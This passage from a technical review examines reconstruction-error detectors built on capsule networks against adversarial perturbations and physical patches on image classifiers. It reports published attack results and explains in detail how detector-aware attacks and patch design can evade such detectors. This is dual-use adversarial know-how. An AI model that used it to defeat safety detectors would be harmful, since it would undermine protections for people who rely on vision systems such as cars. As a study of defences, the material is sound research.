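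Successive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If an odd billboard pushes the error over the threshold in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. False alarms still average 1.5 a second, but they come in long bursts, so requiring five consecutive frames over the threshold removes far fewer of them than it would if frames were independent. The only way to find out how many remain is to test on video from the same camera.

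Requiring repetition can also make a detector miss real attacks. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, take a majority vote over a sliding window of frames that show the same traffic sign. They assume that the car can track the sign perfectly from frame to frame. Unlike the capsule method, their single-image detector checks whether changes such as lossy compression or a shift in brightness alter the classifier's output, but the vote can use any detector's output. They found that longer windows helped more when the single-image detector was more accurate.

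A majority vote would work badly for the detector from the CIFAR-10 example. Suppose it flags 25% of attacked frames and 5% of clean ones, and that frames are independent. Requiring a majority of 11 frames, which is 6, lowers the false-positive rate to about 6 in a million, but it also lowers the detection rate to 3% because the detector misses most attacked frames. Requiring only 3 flagged frames out of 11 raises the detection rate to 54%, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Correlation between frames would move the detection and false-positive rates under both rules back towards 25% and 5%.

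Counting votes throws away how far each error is above the threshold. SelfOracle keeps that information by averaging the errors of the last few frames before comparing them with the threshold, so one freak frame has little effect. Cai and Koutsoukos, who found that alarms based on a single p-value were too frequent, combine a sequence of p-values into a running score called a martingale. In one version, each new p-value multiplies the score by

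$$\epsilon\, p^{\epsilon-1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The score grows large only if unusual images keep coming. In a simulated emergency braking system, their method raised very few false alarms and took less than a second to react to heavy rain.

These methods suit physical attacks because a patch on a sign stays in view as the car approaches. But the car may need the time spent waiting for more frames. Eleven frames last just over a third of a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels five metres in that time.

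### Fog, blur and unfamiliar inputs

The threshold comes from clean images, so anything that makes an image unlike them can raise the error. Fog reduces contrast, and an obstruction hides part of the object. When an object is unfamiliar, the network still assigns it to one of the classes it knows and reconstructs the image from that class's capsule.

Qin and colleagues tested some of these effects on Corrupted MNIST, a version of the digit collection with changes that barely trouble people. Their results for the capsule network include the following:

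| Change to the digits | Misclassified | Misclassified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Contrast | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Fog | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Frost | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Line across the digit | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Rotation | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Spatter | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The capsule network misclassified 92% of the digits with altered contrast, and the detector flagged essentially all of those errors. Convolutional networks with the same decoder left errors unflagged on far more of the images, 32.6% with masking and 49.4% without.

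The capsule network's detector was weakest on blurred digits, where it missed 40% of the errors. One likely reason is that the decoder produces smooth images, so blurred digits are easy to reconstruct. The detector also missed about a third of the errors on rotated digits.

These figures cover only the images that the network misclassified, so they don't show how often the detector flagged digits that the network classified correctly. The network got 98.1% of the spattered digits right, and the second column would be the same whether the detector flagged none of these or all. For a system that has to work outdoors, that missing rate matters as much as the figures in the table.

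Stocco and colleagues trained SelfOracle's autoencoder on normal driving, then added rain, snow, fog and darkness to the simulation. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 4.2% in normal conditions and 13.4% in the altered ones, counting an alarm as false if no crash or road departure followed. The 5% guarantee holds only if new images resemble the calibration images, which images taken in bad weather do not.

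An attack is only one of several possible causes of an alarm. Qin and colleagues present this as an advantage and describe the method as a general detector of inputs outside the training distribution. That is reasonable, because a network that misreads 84% of foggy digits shouldn't be trusted in fog, even without an attack.

An alarm is weak evidence of an attack, however. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, warns that malicious events are usually unusual, but that flagging everything unusual produces far too many false positives. An operator who treated every alarm as sabotage would find that weather had caused most of them. Someone who only wanted to stop traffic might not need an adversarial patch if a harmless sticker raised the error enough to trigger the alarm.

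### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to reject the image. A service that receives photographs from users can ask for another one, though this would turn away 5% of honest users. Rejection also removes some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. On clean MNIST digits, it would cut the rate of errors that get through from 0.6% to 0.2%.

Another option is to send flagged images to a human reviewer. If the million images in the earlier example were one day's uploads, reviewing the 50,000 flagged ones at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours.

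A car must still respond to the road after an alarm. Deng and colleagues suggest handing control to a licensed driver, and Cai and Koutsoukos also mention switching to a different control system. Both take time, and although SelfOracle could predict some crashes up to six seconds ahead, a patch on a stop sign may leave less warning. Stocco and colleagues assume that one alarm starts a recovery procedure and that further alarms have no effect until it ends. This reduces the number of interruptions, but if each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the car would be in recovery almost constantly.

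A graded response fits the numbers better. A single alarm could make the car slow down or check the sign against a map, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The car could hand over control only after several alarms or a much larger error.

### Running cost

The detector adds only one pass through the decoder to the work of classification. Deng and colleagues point out that it doesn't need backpropagation, which computes gradients backwards through the network, and describe it as faster than SentiNet, an earlier patch detector. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector runs a separate network on every image and takes about as long as the network it monitors. The capsule method avoids most of that work because the classifier has already computed the pose.

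For a 28×28 digit, the decoder does about 1.4 million multiplications, one for each of its weights. The classifier does many more because its convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions in the image. The decoder's share of the computation grows with image size, because its last layer has 1,024 separate weights for every pixel value. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so that layer would need about 154 million weights.

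## Results against small perturbations of the whole image

Deng and colleagues took their idea from two earlier studies of perturbations. Frosst and colleagues ran the first tests in 2018. Qin and colleagues extended them with stronger attacks and presented the results at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Both teams set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate.

### The first tests

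Frosst and colleagues compared a capsule network with two convolutional networks, one with the masked decoder and one with the unmasked decoder. They gave all three the same number of parameters and trained them for the same number of passes through the data. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). On clean images, accuracy was about 99% on MNIST, 90–91% on Fashion-MNIST and 89–91% on SVHN. The networks were so close in size and accuracy that neither factor is likely to explain a large difference in detection.

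They first ran a black-box test, perturbing images with the fast gradient sign method on a separate convolutional network and feeding them to the other three networks. The detector worked well on all three. In a white-box test with a stronger attack, which repeats the same method in many small steps, the detector caught attacks "to some degree" on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with every network. On SVHN it worked only with the capsule network. They published these detection rates as graphs, without exact figures.

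They also tried a detector-aware attack. It fooled the classifiers, especially the capsule network, less often than the ordinary version did, but on SVHN the detector could not catch it.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

Qin and colleagues used the same three kinds of network and the same datasets, and published figures. Their two most relevant attacks here are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD takes many small steps towards a wrong label and trims the result after each step so that no pixel changes by more than ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they set ε to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other two datasets. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the wrongly labelled image closest to the original in Euclidean distance, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, which they picked at random,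 while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

Each cell in the table gives the fooling rate and then the undetected success rate, both as percentages of all attacked images. The attacker ignored the detector in every case.

| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, masked | Convolutional, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted PGD | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST, targeted Carlini-Wagner | 99 / 2 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 47 |
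| MNIST, untargeted Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted PGD | 55 / 10 | 89 / 28 | 98 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted PGD | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 68 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 87 |
| SVHN, targeted PGD | 84 / 46 | 99 / 90 | 100 / 86 |
| SVHN, untargeted PGD | 99 / 68 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| SVHN, untargeted Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

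In the first row, targeted PGD fooled the capsule network on 86% of MNIST images, and the detector flagged essentially all of them. Detection worked just as well for the unmasked convolutional network, even though its decoder can use information about the true digit as well as the predicted one. The result can therefore be explained without a mismatch between the label and the reconstruction. Much of it is probably due to the size of the perturbation, up to 8.4 in Euclidean length, because the decoder smooths noise away.

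The Carlini-Wagner attack makes much smaller changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran it on their own undefended MNIST network, and the changes had an average length of 2.05. The mask made a large difference against this attack. In the targeted version, 47% of attacks got past the unmasked network, 8% past the masked one and 2% past the capsule network. These results are better evidence for class-conditional reconstruction than the perfect score against PGD.

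Results got worse as the images became more complex. On SVHN, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the capsule network every time and escaped detection 94% of the time, about as often as if images had been flagged at random. Qin and colleagues attribute this partly to the strength of the attack and partly to their use of Euclidean distance, which measures visual similarity less well for colour photographs than for digits.

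Qin and colleagues claim in their abstract that capsule networks always performed better than convolutional ones. In the body of the paper they write "almost always", which fits their figures better, since the table has two exceptions. On SVHN, the masked convolutional network did slightly better against the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack, with 90% undetected compared with 94% for the capsule network. The gap was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, where untargeted PGD got past the capsule network's detector on 51% of images, compared with 24% for the masked convolutional network and 34% for the unmasked one. The capsule network was harder to fool, but its detector missed 59% of the attacks that did fool it.

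### Attacks that take the detector into account

In the detector-aware version of PGD, the attacker also penalises reconstruction error. Qin and colleagues tuned this attack separately for each network and dataset and reported the highest undetected success rate they could reach. The targeted results are below, again with the fooling rate first.

| Dataset | Capsule network | Convolutional, masked | Convolutional, unmasked |
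|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.7 / 33.7 | 98.6 / 68.1 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.7 / 29.8 | 78.1 / 72.0 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
| SVHN | 82.0 / 79.2 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

The paper gives two versions of the result for the masked network on Fashion-MNIST. The main text gives 89.8% and 84.4%, while the appendix gives the figures shown here and lists the main text's figures under a different, untargeted attack. The appendix is probably right, but the capsule network does better in both versions.

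When the attacker knew about the detector, the undetected success rate against the capsule network rose from 0% to 33.7% on MNIST, from 10% to 29.8% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 46% to 79.2% on SVHN. Untargeted attacks succeeded undetected even more often, at 37.9% on MNIST, 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.5% on SVHN.

The capsule network still has the lowest rates in every row, but on MNIST this is mainly because it was harder to fool. If both numbers in each cell come from the same attack setting, the three detectors were about equally good at catching successful attacks on MNIST, missing 66% for the capsule network, 69% for the masked convolutional network and 75% for the unmasked one. On Fashion-MNIST the capsule network's detector was better, missing 55% of successful attacks compared with 92% and 93% for the other two. On SVHN all three missed more than 96%, no better than random flagging.

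Qin and colleagues also argue that evading the detector makes an attack much less likely to fool the classifier. For the capsule network, this is true only on MNIST, where the fooling rate of targeted PGD fell from 86% to 51% when the attack was also designed to evade the detector. The rate fell only from 55% to 54% on Fashion-MNIST and from 84% to 82% on SVHN.

A stronger attack might succeed more often than those in the table. The published results include detector-aware versions of PGD and two simpler attacks, but not of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On SVHN, the ordinary targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, which ignores the detector, had an undetected success rate of 90% against the capsule network, compared with 79.2% for detector-aware PGD. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only PGD had to keep the change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

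Black-box attacks succeeded far less often. Qin and colleagues trained a second copy of each network, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting MNIST images on the original network. The targeted detector-aware attack fooled the capsule network on 4.2% of images, and both the network and its detector on 1.0%. The figures were 18.3% and 11.0% for the masked convolutional network, and 11.3% and 4.8% for the unmasked one. Most of this protection comes from attacks failing to transfer, so these results are better evidence about the classifiers than about the detectors.

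The capsule network's advantage here may also depend on how Qin and colleagues built the attacks. Each substitute network had the same architecture as its target, so the attacks on the capsule network came from another capsule network. If a capsule network's gradients are poorly suited to building attacks, images made with them will be weak against other networks too. Hinton and colleagues had used a convolutional network to build their black-box attacks, and their capsule network did no better against them than a convolutional one.

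Qin and colleagues also tested the detector on CIFAR-10, using their capsule network with a deeper decoder and 92.2% clean accuracy. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and plotted the undetected success rate of the detector-aware attack against the false-positive rate. The black-box curve lay well below the white-box one. They published no table of these results, so the CIFAR-10 test is hard to compare with the other three.

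### When the altered image looks like the target class

Both teams argue that many of the undetected images should not count as failures, because an adversarial image is supposed to look unchanged to a person. If an attacker alters a photograph of a 5 until people would read it as a 0, then "0" is arguably the right label, and the detector is arguably right not to flag the image.

Frosst and colleagues give mostly visual evidence. They printed ten random SVHN images before and after a detector-aware attack aimed at the label "0", and wrote that several of the results looked like 0s. On Fashion-MNIST, they aimed attacks at the label for trousers. The results looked like trousers only when they attacked the capsule network, and none of the successful attacks on that network started from an image of a shoe.

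Qin and colleagues showed random samples of undetected SVHN attacks on each network. They wrote that many of the images that fooled the capsule network resembled the target class, and that this rarely happened with a standard convolutional network. They also measured how often attacks succeeded for each pair of classes in Fashion-MNIST. With the capsule network, the success rate varied widely and was closely related to how similar the two classes looked. It varied much less with the convolutional networks. They took this as a sign that capsule networks rely on features closer to those people use, since such a network should sometimes confuse a shirt with a T-shirt but hardly ever a bag with a sweater.

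This is a real difference between the networks, and the comparison by pairs doesn't depend on anybody's impression of an image. The claim that images resemble the target class rests on the researchers' own impressions. They knew which class each attack was aiming at, and a person looking for a 0 in a blurred photograph is more likely to find one. Neither paper gives a count, only words such as "several", "many" and "typically". In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) later asked other people to label images that had got past a strengthened version of the detector, and found that these often resembled the target class.

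The resemblance is less surprising the more the attacker could change the image. Frosst and colleagues let the limit on each pixel grow by 0.01 with every step. If they applied the same rule to the detector-aware attack, 100 steps would be enough to turn any black pixel white, and the attacker could draw a 0. Qin and colleagues' SVHN examples are more persuasive because they allowed a change of only 25/255, or about 0.1. But many house numbers stand out only faintly from the wall behind them, so a change of 0.1 may be enough to fade one digit and sketch another.

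The missing count matters because the undetected success rates are so high. On SVHN, 79.2% of targeted detector-aware attacks succeeded undetected against the capsule network. If half of these images looked like the target class, about 40% of all attacks would still be adversarial in the strict sense. For that figure to fall to 10%, about seven of every eight undetected images would have to look like the target.

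When a system is in use, it often doesn't matter whether a person would make the same mistake. Suppose an attacker alters the scan of a cheque so that a bank's software reads a 1 as a 7. The cheque itself still has a 1 on it, so the bank pays the wrong amount whether or not the altered scan would also fool a clerk. Likewise, a car must respond to the actual sign at the roadside, whatever the altered photograph looks like.

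Human review, the usual fallback, can even become less useful when an adversarial image resembles the class the attacker wants. If a bank sends a random sample of scanned cheques to human reviewers, a reviewer can detect an ordinary adversarial image by reading "1" where the software has recorded "7". But if the altered digit looks like a convincing 7, the reviewer will confirm the mistake. The bank then benefits only if the alteration leaves visible traces or someone can check the original cheque.

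The link with visual similarity also means that some of the more dangerous mistakes remain possible. A network that confuses only similar classes could still mistake one speed-limit sign for another that differs by a single digit. Attackers would no longer be able to make the network mistake a stop sign for something quite different, but this useful protection falls well short of security.

### The record of other detectors

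Two years before Qin and colleagues wrote their paper, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They first used their own attack without adapting it to any detector, and six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed. They then designed an attack to evade each detector, and all ten failed. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

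One of these detectors was a network trained to put adversarial images in a separate class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it, but none by an attacker who knew about it. That attacker needed perturbations only about 10% larger. Another detector measured how typical an image's internal features were for its predicted class. It worked fairly well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than their originals.

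Carlini and Wagner's experience with a third detector shows why a failed attack is weak evidence for a defence. This detector ran the classifier many times with random units switched off and flagged images whose labels kept changing. It still caught 60% of the images from their first detector-aware attack. They then worked out why the optimisation was getting stuck and changed the quantity it minimised, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this detector the best of the ten because evading it required much larger changes to the image, though people could not see those changes on CIFAR-10.

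Other detectors have since failed in the same way. Qin and colleagues describe one from 2019 that caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but less than 2% after other researchers designed an attack against it.

Qin and colleagues followed much of Carlini and Wagner's advice for testing detectors. They used strong attacks, went beyond MNIST, and designed an attack against their own method, using the stronger of the two versions they tried. Carlini and Wagner also suggested reporting at least the results at a 1% false-positive rate. Qin and colleagues' tables give results only at 5%, but they also plotted how the results change with the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's findings would lead one to expect both the steep decline from MNIST to SVHN and the later success of an attack designed for capsule networks. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) raised the undetected rate with such an attack in *Effective and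 Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, and warned that the apparent robustness of these networks may be illusory.

Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification offers another way to judge the results. He adds up a detector's errors to get a lower bound on the share of images it handles safely. For the capsule network on MNIST, these errors are the 0.6% of clean images it misclassifies, the 5% of clean images it flags, and the 37.9% of untargeted detector-aware attacks that succeed undetected:

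$$1 - (0.006 + 0.05 + 0.379) = 0.565$$

If no stronger attack exists, the detector handles at least 56.5% of images safely when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. By Tramèr's theorem, there would then be a very slow classifier that is right at least 56.5% of the time against changes of up to 0.15. This is plausible, since a classifier trained on adversarial images in his comparison was right 94% of the time against changes of up to 0.25. The detector passes his test because its results against informed attackers are modest.

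Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of size ε. For each input, the detector searches all images within ε/2 and raises an alarm if any of them gets a different label. A detector built on the 94% classifier would handle 94% of images safely against changes of up to 0.5. The search would take far too long to run exactly, and a stronger attack could lower the 94%. But in principle, training a classifier on adversarial images gives a much better MNIST detector than the capsule network does.

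Detection remains difficult. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the first network's label, using attacks designed to fool both. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the second network flagged about 39% of successful detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10 and 42% on SVHN, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. These detection rates are well above chance, but the pixel limit is less than a third of the one that Qin and colleagues allowed on SVHN. The second network flagged fewer than 3% of attacks on each dataset when they instead limited the Euclidean length of the change, a type of attack not used in its training. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found that attackers can also defeat detectors that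 use reconstruction error to identify AI-generated images.

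## Why a patch or object should raise the error

The detector caught small perturbations well on handwritten digits but poorly on house numbers, especially when the attacker knew about the detector. Deng and colleagues had two reasons to expect better results against patches.

They noted that attackers make patches much as they make perturbations, with only two differences. The attacker limits the patch's area instead of the size of the change to each pixel, and optimises the patch over many images instead of one. They therefore hypothesised that a network behaves similarly under both attacks, so methods for detecting perturbations should also work on patches. They also expected patches to be detectable because people spot them easily.

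If patches act on a network as perturbations do, the detector should have the same strengths and weaknesses against both, and any advantage in detecting patches has to come from the two differences, limited area and reuse across images. An attack can have one of these features without the other, so each needs a separate argument. Brown and colleagues mention universal perturbations, which change every pixel but work on many images, and an attack that changes a single pixel in a single image.

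Deng and colleagues don't spell out how a patch would raise the reconstruction error. The full argument needs five premises:

1. A successful patch makes the wrong class's capsule win.
2. The decoder then draws a typical member of that class, so it redraws the rest of the scene badly.
3. A decoder trained on clean images cannot draw the patch itself.
4. The added error exceeds the normal spread of errors among clean images.
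5. One patch has to work on many images, so its maker cannot tune it to keep the error low on each of them.

So the extra error can come from the scene around the patch, the patch itself, or both. The last premise matters only if the attacker knows about the detector.

### Premise 1: the wrong capsule wins

A capsule network outputs the class with the longest capsule, so a patch can change the label by making another class's capsule the longest, without suppressing the true class. Sabour and colleagues chose a margin loss that scores each class capsule separately so that a network could recognise several digits in one image. A stop-sign capsule can therefore have length 0.90 while a speed-limit capsule has length 0.91, in which case the decoder receives only the speed-limit capsule.

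However, many physical attacks try to make a system miss something rather than mislabel it. Deng and colleagues mention shirts that hide the wearer from a person detector and patches that make a tracking system lose a vehicle. When these attacks succeed, there is no wrong capsule to decode. Brown and colleagues expected that an object detector, which labels each object in a scene separately, would report a toaster where their toaster patch is and label everything else as before.

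The premise therefore holds only for systems that give the whole image one label. Deng and colleagues focused on these systems because the results are easy to demonstrate and measure, and they thought the method could be adapted to more complex ones.

The detector can flag a perturbed image even when the network still classifies it correctly, as happened in a black-box test by Frosst and colleagues. The decoder was reconstructing the correct class in those cases, so the extra error must have come from the perturbation itself or from its effect on the pose.

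### Premise 2: the decoder redraws the scene badly

There is good evidence for this on handwritten digits. For example, the reconstructions of the attacked 6 and 9 looked more like a 1. The reconstruction doesn't have to look like a typical member of the predicted class to differ from the input. For some attacked digits, no capsule produced a sensible picture, and a meaningless picture differs from the input too.

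However, a pose can describe the scene as well as the object. Training rewards the decoder for redrawing the whole image, including the background, from one capsule. The background in MNIST is black, so all sixteen numbers in the pose can describe the digit. In SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, 3s and 7s appear on similar walls. Training therefore favours recording the wall's colour and brightness in the capsules for both digits, because this lowers the error over most of the image. If a patch on a 3 makes the capsule for 7 more active than the capsule for 3, the decoder may still draw the wall correctly and get only the strokes wrong.

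The pose might instead omit the background. Sabour and colleagues wrote that capsules do better when they can model the clutter in an image, but that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. In that case the decoder reconstructs the background poorly even from the correct capsule, and only slightly worse from the wrong one. So the background may contribute little to the difference between clean and attacked images, whether or not the pose records it.

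An exception can arise when backgrounds differ by class. A photograph of a ship usually shows water, so the capsule for ships may have learned to describe water and no other background. If a patch makes the network classify a photograph of a deer as a ship, the decoder could use that capsule to draw the forest as sea. Qin and colleagues found that the predicted class still matters on CIFAR-10. They compared their network, which masks every class capsule except the predicted one, with a version that gave the decoder all of them. The masked version let fewer detector-aware attacks through at the same false-positive rate. But those attacks were perturbations, and the comparison doesn't show whether the extra error came from the object or the background.

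The premise is most plausible when the object being classified fills the image. For example, the decoder would be much more likely to work if a car first cropped the camera image to the sign than if the decoder received the whole street scene.

### Premise 3: the decoder cannot draw the patch

The decoder has never been trained on adversarial patches, so it seems unlikely to reproduce one. However, *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu et al., 2019) describes autoencoders that generalise so well that they also reconstruct anomalies (inputs unlike their training data).

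In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder on MNIST. It also reconstructed plain black images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets, but failed on a shirt. They then trained one on CIFAR-10 and measured its AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a larger error than a random CIFAR-10 photograph. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

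| Unfamiliar images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.006 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.175 |
| Clothes, shoes and bags (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.650 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.655 |
| Random noise | 1.0 |

The autoencoder reconstructed plain grey images better than almost any photograph of the kind it was trained on, even though it had never been trained on plain grey images. The reconstruction error seems to depend more on how complicated an image is than on how much it differs from the training images.

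Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain part of the problem with a linear autoencoder. It encodes an input $x$, written as a row of numbers with the average subtracted, as $xV$, and decodes the result by multiplying by $V^T$. The columns of $V$ are at right angles and have length 1, so $V^TV$ is the identity matrix. For any input of the form $a = cV^T$, the reconstruction is

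$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The error is zero however large $c$ is. For example, if the training points all lie on a diagonal line, as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) do, the autoencoder can learn to describe each point by its position along the line. It then reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, although that point is far from the training data.

Something similar can happen in nonlinear networks. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder, whose encoder passed only two numbers to the decoder, on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched for images that it reconstructed well and found one that looked like none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any normal image was 8.47. Whether this happened depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and the problem sometimes came and went during training.

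A capsule decoder is more restricted than these autoencoders because it must reconstruct the image from the pose of one class. In the 2017 design, the squashing function also keeps the pose vector's length below 1, which should rule out the most extreme extrapolation. The pose matrices in EM routing, which Deng and colleagues used, have no such limit. Limiting the pose to a few values is not enough protection by itself, since Bouman and Heskes found their example with two values.

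The AUC figures also show why a patch that is obvious to people may be easy for a decoder to reconstruct. A plain grey square stuck on a stop sign is conspicuous, but a decoder could reproduce it from only a few numbers. The detector measures pixel differences between the image and its reconstruction, not how much the patch stands out to a person.

An effective patch is unlikely to be plain. It has to look more like the target class to the network than the real object does, and unrestricted optimisation produces busy patterns like the toaster sticker. Busy patterns are closer to noise, which the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. The patch can also appear anywhere and at any angle, so the pose would need to encode its position and rotation as well as its pattern.

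But an attacker can accept a less effective patch in exchange for choosing how it looks. Brown and colleagues forced a patch to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Tie-dye would probably be hard for a decoder to reconstruct too, but the same method could start from a plainer image. It is therefore reasonable to expect a patch to raise the error if it was made without regard to the detector, but much less so if it was designed to evade it.

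Anomaly-detection researchers have tried to stop autoencoders from reconstructing abnormal inputs well. Gong and colleagues build each reconstruction from a few stored records of normal data. Yoon and colleagues noted that this can also worsen the reconstruction of normal images. They instead found images outside the training data that their autoencoder reconstructed well and trained it to reconstruct them badly. Its AUC on plain grey images rose to 0.963. Even so, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, warns that a reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

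### Premise 4: the added error exceeds the normal spread

The detector adds up the error over the whole image, so the rest of the image dilutes the error from a small patch. Let $a$ be the fraction of the image that the patch covers, $e$ the mean squared error inside the patch and $m$ the mean squared error elsewhere. The mean squared error over the whole image is then

$$(1-a)\,m + a\,e$$

For images of one size, a threshold on this quantity works just like a threshold on the Euclidean distance. If the threshold is $T$, and $e$ is larger than $m$, the detector raises an alarm when

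$$a > \frac{T-m}{e-m}$$

These figures are invented, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose the decoder redraws clean images with $m = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.02 and the error inside the patch is 0.1. To reach the threshold, the patch must cover 0.01/0.09, or about 11% of the image. With a busier background, both the usual error and the threshold go up. If $m = 0.02$ and the threshold is 0.04, the patch must cover 0.02/0.08, or 25%.

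An error of 0.1 inside the patch is a reasonable guess for a busy pattern. If its pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the decoder drew flat mid-grey, the error would be 1/12, or about 0.08. For a pattern of pure black and white it would be 0.25. The required area depends heavily on this number:

| Error inside the patch | Area needed, simple background | Area needed, busy background |
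|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 9% |

A patch with an error of 0.02 would not be flagged against the simple background even if it filled the image. If the decoder can reconstruct a patch more accurately than the part of the image the patch covers, adding the patch lowers the total error.

The threshold is also the same for every image, although the network finds some images easier to redraw than others. If the background is a clear sky with an error of 0.005, the patch with an error of 0.1 would need to cover 16% of the image, instead of 11%, to reach the threshold of 0.02. An attacker who can choose the scene could therefore use a larger patch without being detected by picking a background that is easy to redraw.

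Deng and colleagues found that reconstruction errors on clean images were higher on average and varied more on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than on MNIST. They thought this might be due to background noise or to several objects in one image, and suggested that the network may need to learn to separate the object from its background.

This arithmetic assumes that the error outside the patch stays the same. If the decoder draws the wrong class, that error rises, and even a small increase matters because it applies to most of the image. With the simple background, a patch that covers 5% of the image and has an error of 0.1 is flagged if the error elsewhere rises from 0.01 to just 0.016. A small patch can therefore be detected mainly through its effect on the rest of the reconstruction. Scoring the image region by region would also reduce the dilution of the patch's error.

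Dilution is less of a problem when the attacker needs a large patch. Deng and colleagues used patches that covered 40% of the image because smaller ones didn't fool their classifiers. A patch of that size with an error of 0.1 inside it would exceed the threshold against both invented backgrounds. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to reduce the error inside the patch to below 0.035 for the simple background, but only to below 0.07 for the busy one. On larger photographs, where Brown and colleagues fooled classifiers with much smaller patches, the attacker might not need to reduce the error at all.

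### Premise 5: one patch cannot suit every image

Someone who makes a perturbation can adjust it until one particular image has a low reconstruction error. A patch must work in scenes that its maker has never seen. But the maker doesn't need a low error on every image, and can aim for a low average. In simplified form, Deng and colleagues' detector-aware attack looks for the patch $p$ that minimises

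$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[J(x') + \lambda\, d(x')\big]$$

where $x'$ is image $x$ with the patch at location $l$ after transformation $t$, $J$ is small when the target class wins clearly, and $d$ is the reconstruction error. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about evading the detector. If the resulting patch evades detection on six images out of ten, that may be plenty.

An attacked image can also have an error well above average and still pass, because the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of errors on clean images. In the example with the simple background, its error can be twice the usual level.

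Some of the attacker's tuning also carries over from one image to the next, since a plain patch is easy to reconstruct in almost any scene. But the attacker can't determine in advance how well the wrong class's reconstruction will match the scene around the patch. This part of the error depends on the image, so the premise works best where the decoder reconstructs scenes poorly, and it adds little where the pose records the background regardless of class.

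Many real attackers don't need a universal patch either. Someone who wants cars to misread one stop sign can optimise a patch for that sign, its usual background and the directions cars approach from. The distance and light will still vary, but far less than the images in a whole dataset.

The argument still supports a weaker claim, that evading the detector is harder with a patch than with a perturbation. On a 28×28 digit image, an attacker using a perturbation can change all 784 pixels differently for each image. A patch covering 40% of the image has about 310 pixels, and the same design has to work on every image. The patch must also dominate the classifier's decision while remaining easy for the capsule network to reconstruct, and these aims conflict. Only experiments can measure how much effectiveness the attacker has to give up.

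### Four hard cases

If the argument works, adversarial patches trigger the detector, but a detection doesn't necessarily mean that an adversarial patch is present. Of the four cases below, three involve no attack, and the fourth is an attack without a conspicuous patch.

| Case | 1. Wrong capsule wins | 2. Scene redrawn badly | 3. Patch or object hard to draw | 4. Error above normal spread | 5. One design for many images |
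|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sticker | No | No | Often | If it is large or busy | Does not apply |
| Hand over part of a sign | Sometimes | Sometimes | Probably | If it covers enough | Does not apply |
| Real toaster beside a banana | No | Yes | No | Probably | Does not apply |
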